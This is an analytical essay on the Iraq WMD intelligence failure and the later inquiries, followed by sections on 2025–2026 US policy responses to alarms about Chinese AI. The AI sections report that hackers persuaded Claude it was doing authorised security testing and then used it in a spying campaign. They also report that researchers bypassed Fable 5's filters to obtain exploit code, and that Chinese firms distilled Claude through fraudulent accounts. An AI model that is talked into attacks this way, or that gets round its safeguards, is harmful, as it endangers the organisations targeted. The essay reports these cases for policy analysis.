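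In 2002 and early 2003, most Americans supported invading Iraq only under certain conditions. In June 2002, 65 percent told the Chicago Council that the United States should invade only with UN approval and allied support, while 20 percent said it should invade even if it had to act alone. In late February 2003, three weeks before the invasion, 31 percent thought Iraq was so dangerous that the United States had to act at once. Majorities wanted to wait for UN approval (64 percent) and to give the inspectors more time (62 percent).

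Officials did not act as though the public was pressing them to invade. *The War over Iraq* (2005), a study of how the administration sold the war, notes that people were receptive soon after the attacks, at least in principle. But the administration concluded that it could not sustain this support without an aggressive campaign.

The polls fit the claim that the public permitted the war but did not demand it. This permission still helped Bush, particularly when members of Congress had to vote a few weeks before an election. It was also less conditional than people had said. Gershkoff and Kushner found that 55 percent would support the war without UN authorisation, so many who preferred to wait would support the war if Bush did not wait. They attribute about nine points of the final support to people rallying behind the president when the war began. A majority of Americans still thought the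 war had been the right decision in November 2003, though the share had fallen from 68 percent in May to 57 percent as searchers continued to find no weapons.

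## The inquiries and the dispute over causes, 2003–2026

In the autumn of 2003, as support for the war slipped, the Iraq Survey Group was still searching for the weapons. Its first head, David Kay, reported in October that his teams had found remnants of weapons programmes, including a hidden network of laboratories, but no weapons. He resigned in January 2004, and Charles Duelfer, a former UN weapons inspector, replaced him, according to the Acronym Institute. Duelfer writes in *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD* that the group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, when he published its findings.

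### What Iraq had destroyed, and why it left doubt

According to the key findings published with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the report's chapter on Saddam's aims, Iraq secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and its nuclear scientists' expertise decayed afterwards. The searchers found only a few old chemical shells that Iraq had abandoned.

The biological programme lasted longer. Iraq apparently got rid of its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, but it kept expanding Al Hakam, its main plant for making biological agents, until 1994. It gave up the programme only in late 1995, when the economy was at its worst and the discovery of continuing work could have kept Saddam from getting the sanctions lifted.

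Duelfer's team concluded that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once the sanctions ended, starting with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons. By 2003 Iraq could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. Defenders of the war often cite the conclusion about Saddam's intent, though the evidence for it is thinner than the evidence that the weapons were gone. The investigators found no written plan and relied on senior Iraqis, by then prisoners, who said they had understood his wishes from long acquaintance and occasional remarks. If the prisoners were right, Saddam was a long-term danger whom the sanctions were still restraining.

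According to *Regime Strategic Intent*, Saddam did not prove that he had disarmed because he was trying to satisfy the UN and frighten Iran at the same time. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s and had helped save his government more than once. He told his American questioner that the inspectors' uncertainty made Iran hesitate, and he feared that a full inspection would expose Iraq's weakness. By late 2002 he had also persuaded himself that the Americans would not invade, since they already had the military presence they wanted in the region. At worst, he expected another short bombing campaign like the one in 1998.

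The bluff against Iran has become the standard explanation, but it depends heavily on what Saddam and his aides said in captivity, and one aide said Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who used captured Iraqi records for a 2020 article, puts more weight on Iraq's fear that each new admission about past cheating would bring more accusations, and on officials who disobeyed orders. Some scientists also would not account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared him, which a foreign analyst could hardly have guessed.

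PBS (2004) reported that Duelfer had expected to find more, and that the Iraqi government's habit of avoiding written records had made his work harder. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he allowed for a small possibility that some weapons remained, but later discoveries of old shells have not changed the main conclusions.

### What each inquiry could ask

The failure to find weapons led to several official investigations in Washington and London. Governments and legislators decided what the investigators could examine, which strongly affected whom the investigators blamed.

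| Inquiry | Subject | Left out | Main verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | The agencies' work on Iraq | How officials used it | Most key judgments overstated or unsupported |
| Butler, 2004 | British intelligence, including its use in the dossier | The political decision for war | Dossier went to the outer limits of the intelligence; no deliberate distortion |
| WMD Commission, 2005 | The agencies' work on Iraq and other countries | How officials used it | Agencies "dead wrong"; no politicisation |
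| Senate committee, 2008 | Officials' public statements | Private deliberations; the UN inspectors' findings | Many statements supported but too certain; some unsupported |
| Chilcot, 2016 | British policy from 2001 to 2009 | A ruling on whether the war was legal | War was not a last resort; the threat was presented with unjustified certainty |

Republicans on the Senate committee wanted to examine only the quality of the intelligence, while Democrats also wanted to examine whether it supported the administration's statements. In February 2004 the committee agreed to leave officials' statements for a second phase. In its first report, published four months before a presidential election, it therefore blamed the agencies. The Iraq Inquiry summarises the report's main explanation as "group think", a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The agencies had formal procedures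 for challenging such presumptions but did not use them.

Bush created the WMD Commission by an executive order that gave it no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence. The commissioners did interview policymakers, but only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. They took no testimony under oath and could not assign blame to individuals.

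Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, worked under a similar restriction. The Liberal Democrats, who had opposed the war, refused to join his committee because it would not examine the politicians' decision. He could examine the dossier, however, and concluded that the government should not have included the 45-minute claim without explaining what it referred to. He also criticised Blair's circle for making decisions informally, often without papers that other ministers could study.

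The second phase of the Senate inquiry then stalled for years over its scope and over access to documents and officials. In November 2005 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, invoked a rarely used rule to force the Senate into a closed session about the delay. According to Crail, the committee eventually compared five major speeches and other statements with hundreds of intelligence documents from before the invasion. It found that the intelligence supported most general claims about Iraq's weapons but not specific ones, such as the claim that Iraq had underground weapons facilities that air strikes could not destroy.

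This test was useful but rather narrow. The committee did not examine statements made before the summer of 2002. An official could also pass the test by quoting one secret report accurately and leaving out another that contradicted it. The committee noted that the executive branch can declassify whatever suits it, but did not pursue the problem.

Only the British inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which Prime Minister Gordon Brown set up in 2009, could follow the whole path from policy to intelligence to war. Chilcot published Blair's private notes to Bush, including one from July 2002 that began by promising to be with him "whatever". He concluded that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options for disarmament, and that ministers and officials should have challenged the intelligence. Blair's defence had changed little since 2004, when he said that most people had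 believed in the stockpiles and that Saddam was a threat anyway.

Chilcot had no power over American witnesses and could not publish Bush's side of the correspondence. The United States has never held a comparable inquiry into its own decision. Inquiries that investigated only analysts blamed them, while Chilcot, who could also investigate ministers, blamed both groups. The early verdicts on the agencies were well supported, but they explain why the estimate was wrong rather than why Bush invaded.

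### Did policymakers bend the intelligence?

The commissioners' finding that nobody had politicised the weapons intelligence was stronger than critics sometimes admit. They considered the CIA's broad definition, which covers intelligence officers skewing their judgments to please policymakers, even without orders from above. Every analyst they questioned denied changing a judgment under political pressure. A former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had dissented on the nuclear programme, said policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer on Iraq.

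Three Democratic senators disagreed, arguing in 2004 that officials had pressured analysts by, among other things, "repetitively tasking" them to revise their judgments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The commissioners thought persistent questions were legitimate, even from officials who disliked the first answer, and urged Bush to push the agencies harder. They were right in principle, but if officials question only the answers they dislike, the errors that go uncorrected will mostly be ones that support what they already want to believe.

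Paul Pillar, who coordinated the agencies' assessments on the Middle East from 2000 to 2005, made the best-known case that analysts were under subtler pressure. At a 2006 meeting recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq*, he said the investigators had essentially asked analysts whether anyone had twisted their arms. He thought the real influence came from policymakers' questions, which determined what analysts spent their time on, and from the review process, where drafts that suited the policy got through more easily because managers wanted to avoid "the unpleasantness of placing unwelcome assessments on the policymaker's desk".

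Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, replied that his staff had interviewed more than 250 analysts, including Pillar, and that none had reported pressure at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *(Update) “Politicized” Intelligence and the CIA* (2006). This is a reasonable complaint about Pillar's timing, but it does not answer his argument, because people cannot report an influence they have not noticed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Politicizing intelligence?* objected that, on Pillar's own account, the pressure came from managers inside the agencies.

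A staff survey from April 2004 gives some support to that objection. In the CIA's weapons centre, 17 percent of analysts said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's whole analytical branch. The weapons centre had a problem with dissent, but apparently no worse than offices working on subjects unrelated to the war.

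Joshua Rovner's *Fixing the Facts* (2011) studies intelligence and politics in several American and British cases. He argues that leaders are most tempted to bend intelligence after they have publicly committed themselves to a policy that faces serious opposition at home, because the agencies' endorsement helps them win over doubters. His argument fits the autumn of 2002 well, particularly the public white paper, but it explains the origin of the errors less well, since Curveball began talking in 2000 and the CIA reached its view of the aluminium tubes in 2001.

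Two comparisons also count against pressure as the main cause. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had the weapons, although some of their information came from the same sources. American analysts mostly did not give way on Iraq's alleged alliance with al-Qaeda, even though officials pushed them harder on that than on the weapons. Pillar himself called the alliance "a manufactured issue" and the belief in the weapons a genuine mistake.

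The case for politicisation is stronger for early 2003, when the agencies did not revise their estimate despite the inspectors' reports. The day before Powell's speech, the American officer who had met Curveball raised his doubts about him with a CIA official, who replied by email that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curveball said or didn't say". The official had concluded that the doubts no longer mattered, though nobody had told him to ignore them, and others may have stopped checking the evidence for the same reason.

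### Less certain, but still wrong

Jervis, a political scientist who also reviewed intelligence failures for the CIA, concluded that without pressure or avoidable mistakes, the analysts would have been less certain but would not have reached a fundamentally different judgment. Saddam's record made it more plausible that he had banned weapons than that he did not. Jervis thought the evidence was good enough to find against Saddam in a civil suit but not to convict him in a criminal trial.

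Pillar agrees with him about the weapons, and the commissioners in effect did too. They wrote that an estimate based openly on Saddam's past conduct would still have been wrong, but far more defensible.

This is convincing for chemical and biological weapons, but less so for the nuclear programme. The majority behind the nuclear judgment would have disappeared if the CIA and the DIA had accepted the Energy Department's analysis of the tubes. Better work could therefore have reversed the claim that frightened Congress most, although it could not have shown that Saddam had given up his ambitions.

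### Explanations of the war

Something other than the intelligence may have made Bush want to invade. Leffler argues in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* that it was mainly fear, and that Bush's sense of American power and excessive confidence in it then made war seem a workable remedy. This explains the timing well, since Bush had shown little urgency about Iraq before September 2001. It doesn't explain as well why fear of terrorists led him to invade Iraq, when the intelligence agencies doubted that Saddam would arm terrorists.

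The existing aim of regime change explains much of the rest. But Rumsfeld, Wolfowitz and its other advocates had failed to get an invasion before the attacks, so that aim alone does not explain the war either.

Ahsan Butt, in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (2019), argues that the war was meant as a display of power. In his view, American leaders wanted to restore their reputation for crushing challengers after a humiliating attack, and Afghanistan was too weak an opponent for a victory there to do so. Rumsfeld's and Feith's memos from September 2001 are among the best evidence for his argument. It is less clear that Bush thought this way. The Pentagon also took serious precautions against chemical attack, so officials' fear of Iraqi weapons was at least partly real, though they could also have wanted to display American power.

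Oil matters more as background to the war than as its motive. It made the Gulf important to Washington and gave Saddam the means to rearm. Many critics thought the war was about oil, and Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, wrote in 2007 that it largely was. Pentagon planners did mean to seize the oilfields, but they also wanted to keep Saddam from burning them and to pay for a new Iraqi government. If Washington had only wanted the oil, it could have lifted the sanctions and bought it. When Iraq auctioned its big fields in 2009, most of the contracts went to non-American companies, including Chinese ones.

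Frank Harvey challenges the search for motives inside Bush's circle. In *Explaining the Iraq War* (2011), he argues that Al Gore would probably have gone to war too if he had won the 2000 election. Gore and his advisers had long taken a hard line on Saddam. Harvey thinks they would have sought authority from Congress, threatened force to get the inspectors back in, and been unable to back down when Saddam cooperated only partly.

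Harvey is right that many Democrats shared the assumptions that made the war possible. But in September 2002 Gore warned publicly that attacking Iraq would damage the campaign against al-Qaeda. Harvey treats this as a disagreement about method, but the choice in March 2003 was about method, because Blix was asking for more months of inspections. It is also hard to say who in a Gore administration would have pressed for an attack on Iraq at a meeting like the one at Camp David.

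### Without the attacks, or with an honest estimate

An invasion in 2003 is very hard to imagine without the attacks of 11 September. Public support for attacking Iraq had not led Clinton to invade in 1998, and in August 2001 Bush's advisers were still arguing about armies of Iraqi exiles. Blair told the Chilcot inquiry that after the attacks the "calculus of risk" had changed, although Saddam's behaviour had not. A later war would still have been possible, since the sanctions were weakening and Iraqi gunners might eventually have shot down an American pilot, but Bush would have needed another occasion for it.

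The effect of an accurate estimate is harder to judge. No agency could have reported with confidence that the weapons were gone. At most, it could have reported that the evidence was weak, which might not have dissuaded the people who most wanted war. A 2016 post on the political blog Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that administration officials treated uncertainty about the weapons as a reason for war in itself.

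Bush later said that he would have invaded even if he had known the truth about Iraq's weapons. People are poor judges of what they would have done, and he had reason not to call the war a mistake. Still, the intelligence agencies had already given him an argument against invading, since they thought Saddam was unlikely to use his weapons unless the United States invaded. Pillar makes this point in a passage quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012).

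An honest estimate could have mattered more in Congress, but the votes were not close. Defeating the resolution in the Senate, where Cheney could break a tie, would have required 28 of its 77 supporters to switch, which meant nearly all of the 29 Democrats among them, or some Republicans as well. In the House, all 81 Democratic supporters could have switched and the resolution would still have passed, by 215 votes to 214. A weaker estimate might more easily have delayed the vote until after the election, or persuaded Powell to resist. These effects are plausible, but nobody can prove them.

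### What the war cost

About 4,500 American and 179 British service members died in the war. Chilcot's inquiry put Iraqi deaths by July 2009 at 150,000 or more, most of them civilians. In 2023 Neta Crawford, of Brown University's Costs of War project, estimated that fighting in Iraq and Syria since 2003 had directly killed 550,000 to 580,000 people. Syria's civil war had its own causes, so not all of those deaths resulted from the invasion of Iraq. But the Islamic State, which fought in both countries, grew out of the insurgency against the American occupation.

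Crawford put the cost to the American government at about $1.8 trillion by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' care until 2050. Before the invasion, the White House budget director had suggested $50 to $60 billion.

### New standards for analysts

Long after the October 2002 estimate's findings had begun to prove wrong, one of its main authors told the commissioners that he would still give it an "A". They took him to mean that it had met the agencies' existing standards, and they thought those standards were the problem.

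Some changes came quickly. In September 2004 the CIA began to give analysts fuller descriptions of its human sources, partly so that they could tell whether matching reports came from the same source or from independent ones. The council that produces the estimates started asking agencies to check the sources of their reports before it used those reports. A law passed that December created a director of national intelligence, who replaced the CIA director as head of all the intelligence agencies.

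The director's office issued common analytic standards in 2007. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain how sure they are. A later version gives probability words fixed meanings, so that "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. In Britain, Butler had found that readers thought "likely" and "probable" meant different things, while analysts used them interchangeably.

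These rules address faults in the Iraq estimate. Under them, an analyst could not call Curveball "credible" without saying that no American had been able to question him about his claims. Thomas Fingar, who chaired the council after the war, tried to apply the lessons in a 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, according to a review of his book *Reducing Uncertainty*. But the standards apply to analysts and do not oblige a president to ask for an estimate, read it or describe it accurately.

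Published intelligence about Iran has since not reliably restrained presidents. In the 2007 estimate, the agencies stated publicly that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and Bush wrote in his memoirs that this had tied his hands militarily. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. When reporters reminded President Donald Trump of this in June, he said he didn't care what she had said, and within days American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. International inspectors had measured Iran's large stock of highly enriched uranium, so the dispute was about Iran's intentions, not whether the material existed. The United States attacked Iran again in 2026. Publishing the agencies' judgment let outsiders see that the president disagreed with it, but did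 not prevent either attack.

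## Alarms about Chinese AI and the policies attached to them, 2025–2026

No AI accident or attack has yet had political consequences like those of 11 September. But since January 2025 there have been several smaller alarms about Chinese AI, or about China obtaining American AI, and people with measures to promote have used most of these alarms. The useful questions about each alarm are who already wanted which measure, whether that measure would have done much about the event, and what the government adopted.

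Three existing agendas come up repeatedly. Chip controls restrict exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Biden administration imposed the main ones on China from 2022. The compute buildout is the expansion of data centres, chip supply and power plants for AI. Military AI is AI that armed forces use for intelligence, targeting, planning or weapons. All three had powerful supporters before the first alarm. In 2024 a congressional commission on China went further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to build AI that could match the most competent people at most mental work (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

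### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Rinehart (2025), in *AI's Emerging Paradox*, judged that it matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), DeepSeek had reported in December that training an earlier model cost $5.6 million, though this covered only the final training run. When investors reacted on 27 January, American shares lost more than $1 trillion, Fortune (2025) reported, and President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries".

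David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, used R1 to argue for lighter regulation. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that R1 showed Trump was "right to rescind the Biden EO". That order, which Joe Biden issued in 2023, required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, among other things. Trump had rescinded it on 20 January, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, a week before the market fell. He was keeping a campaign pledge, according to the Lexington Institute's *Trump Cleans Up AI Policy to Beat China*, so R1 can hardly have been the reason.

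Sacks argued that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies" while China did nothing similar. He offered little evidence that reporting safety tests had slowed anyone down. DeepSeek had caught up by training more cheaply and, as Sacks himself believed, by copying OpenAI's models. Repealing the order addressed neither, so this was a mild case of redirection, mild because the decision to repeal it had already been made.

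The compute buildout also came before the alarm. Trump had announced a privately funded $500 billion programme of AI infrastructure days before the market fell. R1 might have weakened the case for it, since investors sold shares partly because they feared good models would need fewer chips. Sacks instead told an interviewer that China was close behind. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* described the interview as explaining why American data centres mattered. He could still have been right about the data centres, because people may use much more AI when it becomes cheaper.

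Analysts disagreed about what R1 meant for chip controls. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use chips more efficiently. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) concluded the opposite a day later, and RAND called for smarter controls. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had argued for stricter controls a few weeks before the release and now thought they were even more important.

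What R1 implies for the controls depends on their purpose. If a more efficient method doubles what every developer gets from a chip, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps its tenfold advantage. Someone who wants American companies to stay ahead can therefore reasonably see R1 as no reason to give up the controls. But someone who wants to keep China from gaining a particular ability, such as expert hacking, should be more worried. A more efficient method lets a company with few chips reach that ability sooner, so the controls cause less delay.

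R1 was also weak evidence for anyone who would have drawn the same conclusion if the model had been poor. A supporter of the controls could have taken a poor Chinese model as proof that they were working and a good one as proof that they needed tightening. An opponent could have called the controls unnecessary if the model was poor and useless if it was good.

In April the House Select Committee on China published a report accusing DeepSeek of passing Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and manipulating information to suit the party (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). Gizmodo reported that the members wanted to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models. This would directly reduce the risk to government data. Their other proposals included wider export controls, more money to enforce them, and faster AI adoption, according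 to the law firm Mintz (2025). Enforcement was relevant if DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips, but faster American adoption would not have stopped anything the committee accused DeepSeek of doing.

The day before the committee published its report, the administration told Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within earlier limits, and expected to lose $5.5 billion that quarter, according to Tech Policy Press. The licence requirement lasted about three months. It was more clearly connected to R1 than the other measures that followed the model, since Chinese developers relied heavily on American chips.

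### A spying campaign run with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It believed the Chinese state was sponsoring them, though some outside researchers complained that it had published too little evidence to check. The hackers had convinced Claude that it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and said the hackers broke into a few of the targets.

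People again responded with measures they already favoured. Senator Chris Murphy called for urgent regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that companies were frightening people to get freely available models regulated out of existence. Anthropic urged defenders to use AI more, which was sensible advice but also served its commercial interests, since it sells AI.

The hackers had used an American model running on American companies' computers. Chip controls would therefore have done little to stop them, though they might slow China's development of a model that could replace Claude. Anthropic took less ambitious measures that fitted the event, closing the accounts and warning the victims. Companies could also check more carefully who their customers are and share what they learn about attacks.

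Officials cited AI-assisted hacking as a Chinese threat. In March 2026 Gabbard, the intelligence director, told senators about an extortion operation in August 2025 in which the attackers used an AI tool against health services, emergency services and religious institutions. Defense One (2026) described the operation as run by China. Anthropic had published a very similar case that same August, but had blamed a cybercriminal and named no country. Gabbard may have had other intelligence. If she did not, someone had changed the attribution from an unnamed criminal to China within seven months.

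### Copying American models

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House China committee that DeepSeek was still copying its models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In this technique, called distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

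The accusation was already a year old. MRC Free Speech America (2025) quotes Sacks saying in January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI. The House China committee reached the same conclusion that April and recommended limits on exporting AI models to China. The American companies had a motive to make the accusation, since the Chinese companies were undercutting their prices, but they were also best placed to see what was happening on their own accounts.

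Anthropic argued that the copying strengthened the case for chip controls, because a company needs chips to train a model on what it has copied. It does need some, but training on another model's answers takes far less computing than building a leading model from scratch, so limiting chips is a blunt way to prevent copying. Stricter checks on new accounts and limits on suspicious use would do more. If distillation accounts for much of China's progress, R1 would be weaker evidence that Chinese engineers could catch up through ingenuity and a few chips, which would weaken one argument against the controls.

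By the summer of 2026 the government had used export controls against Anthropic, an American company, to restrict access to AI models.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, which only a few trusted organisations received, was better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with filters to block dangerous requests, and anyone could use it.

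Three days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

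Amazon researchers set this off by reporting that they had found a way around Fable's filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the exploit. If these tests were sound, Chinese spies could already do with a Chinese model everything the bypass would have let them do with Fable.

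Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. The officials still had better grounds for their general worry than the evidence that prompted them to act. Mythos could help an attacker, and the law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the risk of foreign military use had a factual basis. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a bypass that unlocked a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. A short pause to check whether the Amazon researchers had found one was defensible.

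A worldwide ban on foreign users was much harder to defend. The bypass would have worked just as well for an American, or for a spy posing as one. Anthropic's fix was to train a new filter that stopped the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for foreigners from every country. The Commerce Department had also long advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to regulate remote use. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

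Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control office, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the order was based on a call from Amazon's chief executive and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his office had done that evaluation, he said that was another part of the department's job. If other departments had reviewed the order, someone might have asked whether other models could do the same thing.

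Some people suspected a different motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Others thought the company had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its model was. Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Such brief controls don't look much like a plan to cripple the company, although the earlier dispute may have made officials quicker to act.

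The order also helped a recently stalled push by some officials to have the government examine powerful models before release. In May Trump had dropped a draft order requiring this, partly because Sacks and others persuaded him that a 90-day review would help Chinese competitors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version instead, under which companies could give the government access up to 30 days before release.

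After the ban, the scheme looked less voluntary. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, DW reported, and promised officials earlier access to its models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. Later that summer, officials told leading American developers that the government would review their new models.

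Pre-release testing is a reasonable response to models that can break into computer networks. But the government had already tested Fable before its release and, according to a person close to the company, had approved it. Officials also exempted models that anyone can download and modify, including many Chinese ones. They could not easily have made Chinese companies submit their models, but the exemption covers systems that a foreign military can use without permission.

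### The House review of the 9/11 Commission

Members of both parties released the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) on 31 August, shortly before the 25th anniversary of the hijackings, at the Pennsylvania memorial to the passengers of Flight 93 (Byers, 2026, *House Intel Committee Releases Bipartisan 9/11 Commission Review Report*). No AI attack had prompted the review. The members used the memory of 2001 to argue for 20 recommendations, one of which concerned AI directly.

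The House Intelligence Committee warned that advanced models could make it "significantly easier" for terrorists to carry out destructive attacks, for example with biological weapons. It admitted that it had no single answer and wrote that policymakers "must carefully consider" how to prevent this. It also urged the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, with testing, human oversight and protection for civil liberties. In *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report*, Pearl (2026) mocked the committee for giving so many warnings without naming a specific measure that might prevent an AI disaster.

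His criticism is fair. Faster adoption of better software might help an agency notice a plot sooner, but it would not stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen. Testing models for such abilities, filtering their answers and checking who orders synthetic DNA would address that more directly. The House China committee had also recommended faster adoption in 2025, when the concern was DeepSeek rather than terrorism.

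One of the committee's witnesses, Benjamin Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University, compared the situation with AI to the "failure of imagination" before September 2001, a phrase that Wolfowitz had used about Iraq. More specifically, Buchanan said that the most important information about AI is inside private companies and the government is slow to learn of it. But he also urged Congress to do everything it could to deny China advanced AI. That would affect terrorists only indirectly, though it might hinder them a little by delaying powerful Chinese models that anyone can download. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing China has its own dangers, including weaker safety practices, and doubt that China is yet set on a race to superintelligence.

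The committee's members drew lessons from Iraq, recalling the pressure to connect Saddam with al-Qaeda and warning against groupthink. They recommended that analysts look back at past judgments and ask whether evidence against a theory had existed. They also recommended asking whether the same reports about another country would have led to the same conclusion, which would have been a useful question when analysts assessed Iraq's efforts to buy aluminium tubes.

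Elsewhere in the report, they called for an approach to covert hostile acts that "lowers the bar on evidentiary proof" of a foreign government's intentions. They reasoned that China and Russia often act in small, deniable steps, so an agency that waits for proof of each one may miss the campaign. This difficulty is real, but a lower standard of proof also makes it easier to find a campaign where there is none, as Feith's staff did when they treated many weak reports as a pattern.

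The committee's treatment of data centres shows how quickly a tentative claim can be treated as fact. Citing public reporting, its members wrote that China and Russia "may now be" exploiting American arguments about new AI data centres. A few pages later they quoted a witness, Seth Jones, who listed Chinese influence operations against data centres, without qualification, as an example of what China does. The members accepted that local concerns about costs were legitimate. Even if Chinese accounts are spreading those concerns, that does not make them wrong or show that many opponents got them from China. But supporters of the compute buildout could use the claim to dismiss opponents without answering them.

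### Chips for China

Trump loosened chip controls during this period, which suggests that the alarms did not simply give China hawks what they wanted. In July 2025 he met Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and then let the company resume H20 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. On 8 December, less than four weeks after Anthropic reported the spying campaign, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

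Other controls loosened too. The administration revoked a Biden rule that had limited sales of the best chips outside a group of close allies, and it had not agreed on a replacement by the summer of 2026. Some American companies concluded that they could now sell advanced chips to Chinese firms operating outside China. As of July 2026, Kessler's office had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

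Critics contrasted this with the order against Anthropic. Ball found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from American models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called the administration's position on export controls "incoherent".

The case for selling the chips is serious. Sacks wanted the world to depend on American technology, and export controls may encourage China to smuggle chips or improve its own. But the sales did not address the spying or the copying, and they gave Chinese developers more of the computing power they lacked.

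The sales also show how AI policy differs from policy on Iraq in 2002. An alarm helps people who have a measure ready, but in this case several groups had conflicting measures ready. Supporters of chip controls faced opposition from Nvidia, which had billions of dollars at stake and direct access to the president. The president was also trying to negotiate with Xi Jinping, China's leader, and took Huang with him to China. The few people who still defended containment before the Iraq war had no industry of that size behind them.

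## How blame for an AI crisis would be established and checked

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot. CNN disclosed the episode that September. Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the report caused immediate alarm and that the military began planning to intercept the ship.

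### The ship and the chatbot

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst working for Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. CNN's text, quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), adds that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report and found the mistake.

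CNN's four sources were anonymous. One called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", though the second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon told Ornedo that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026). The story is credible because four people knew of the episode and the Pentagon did not deny it, but outsiders cannot yet check it.

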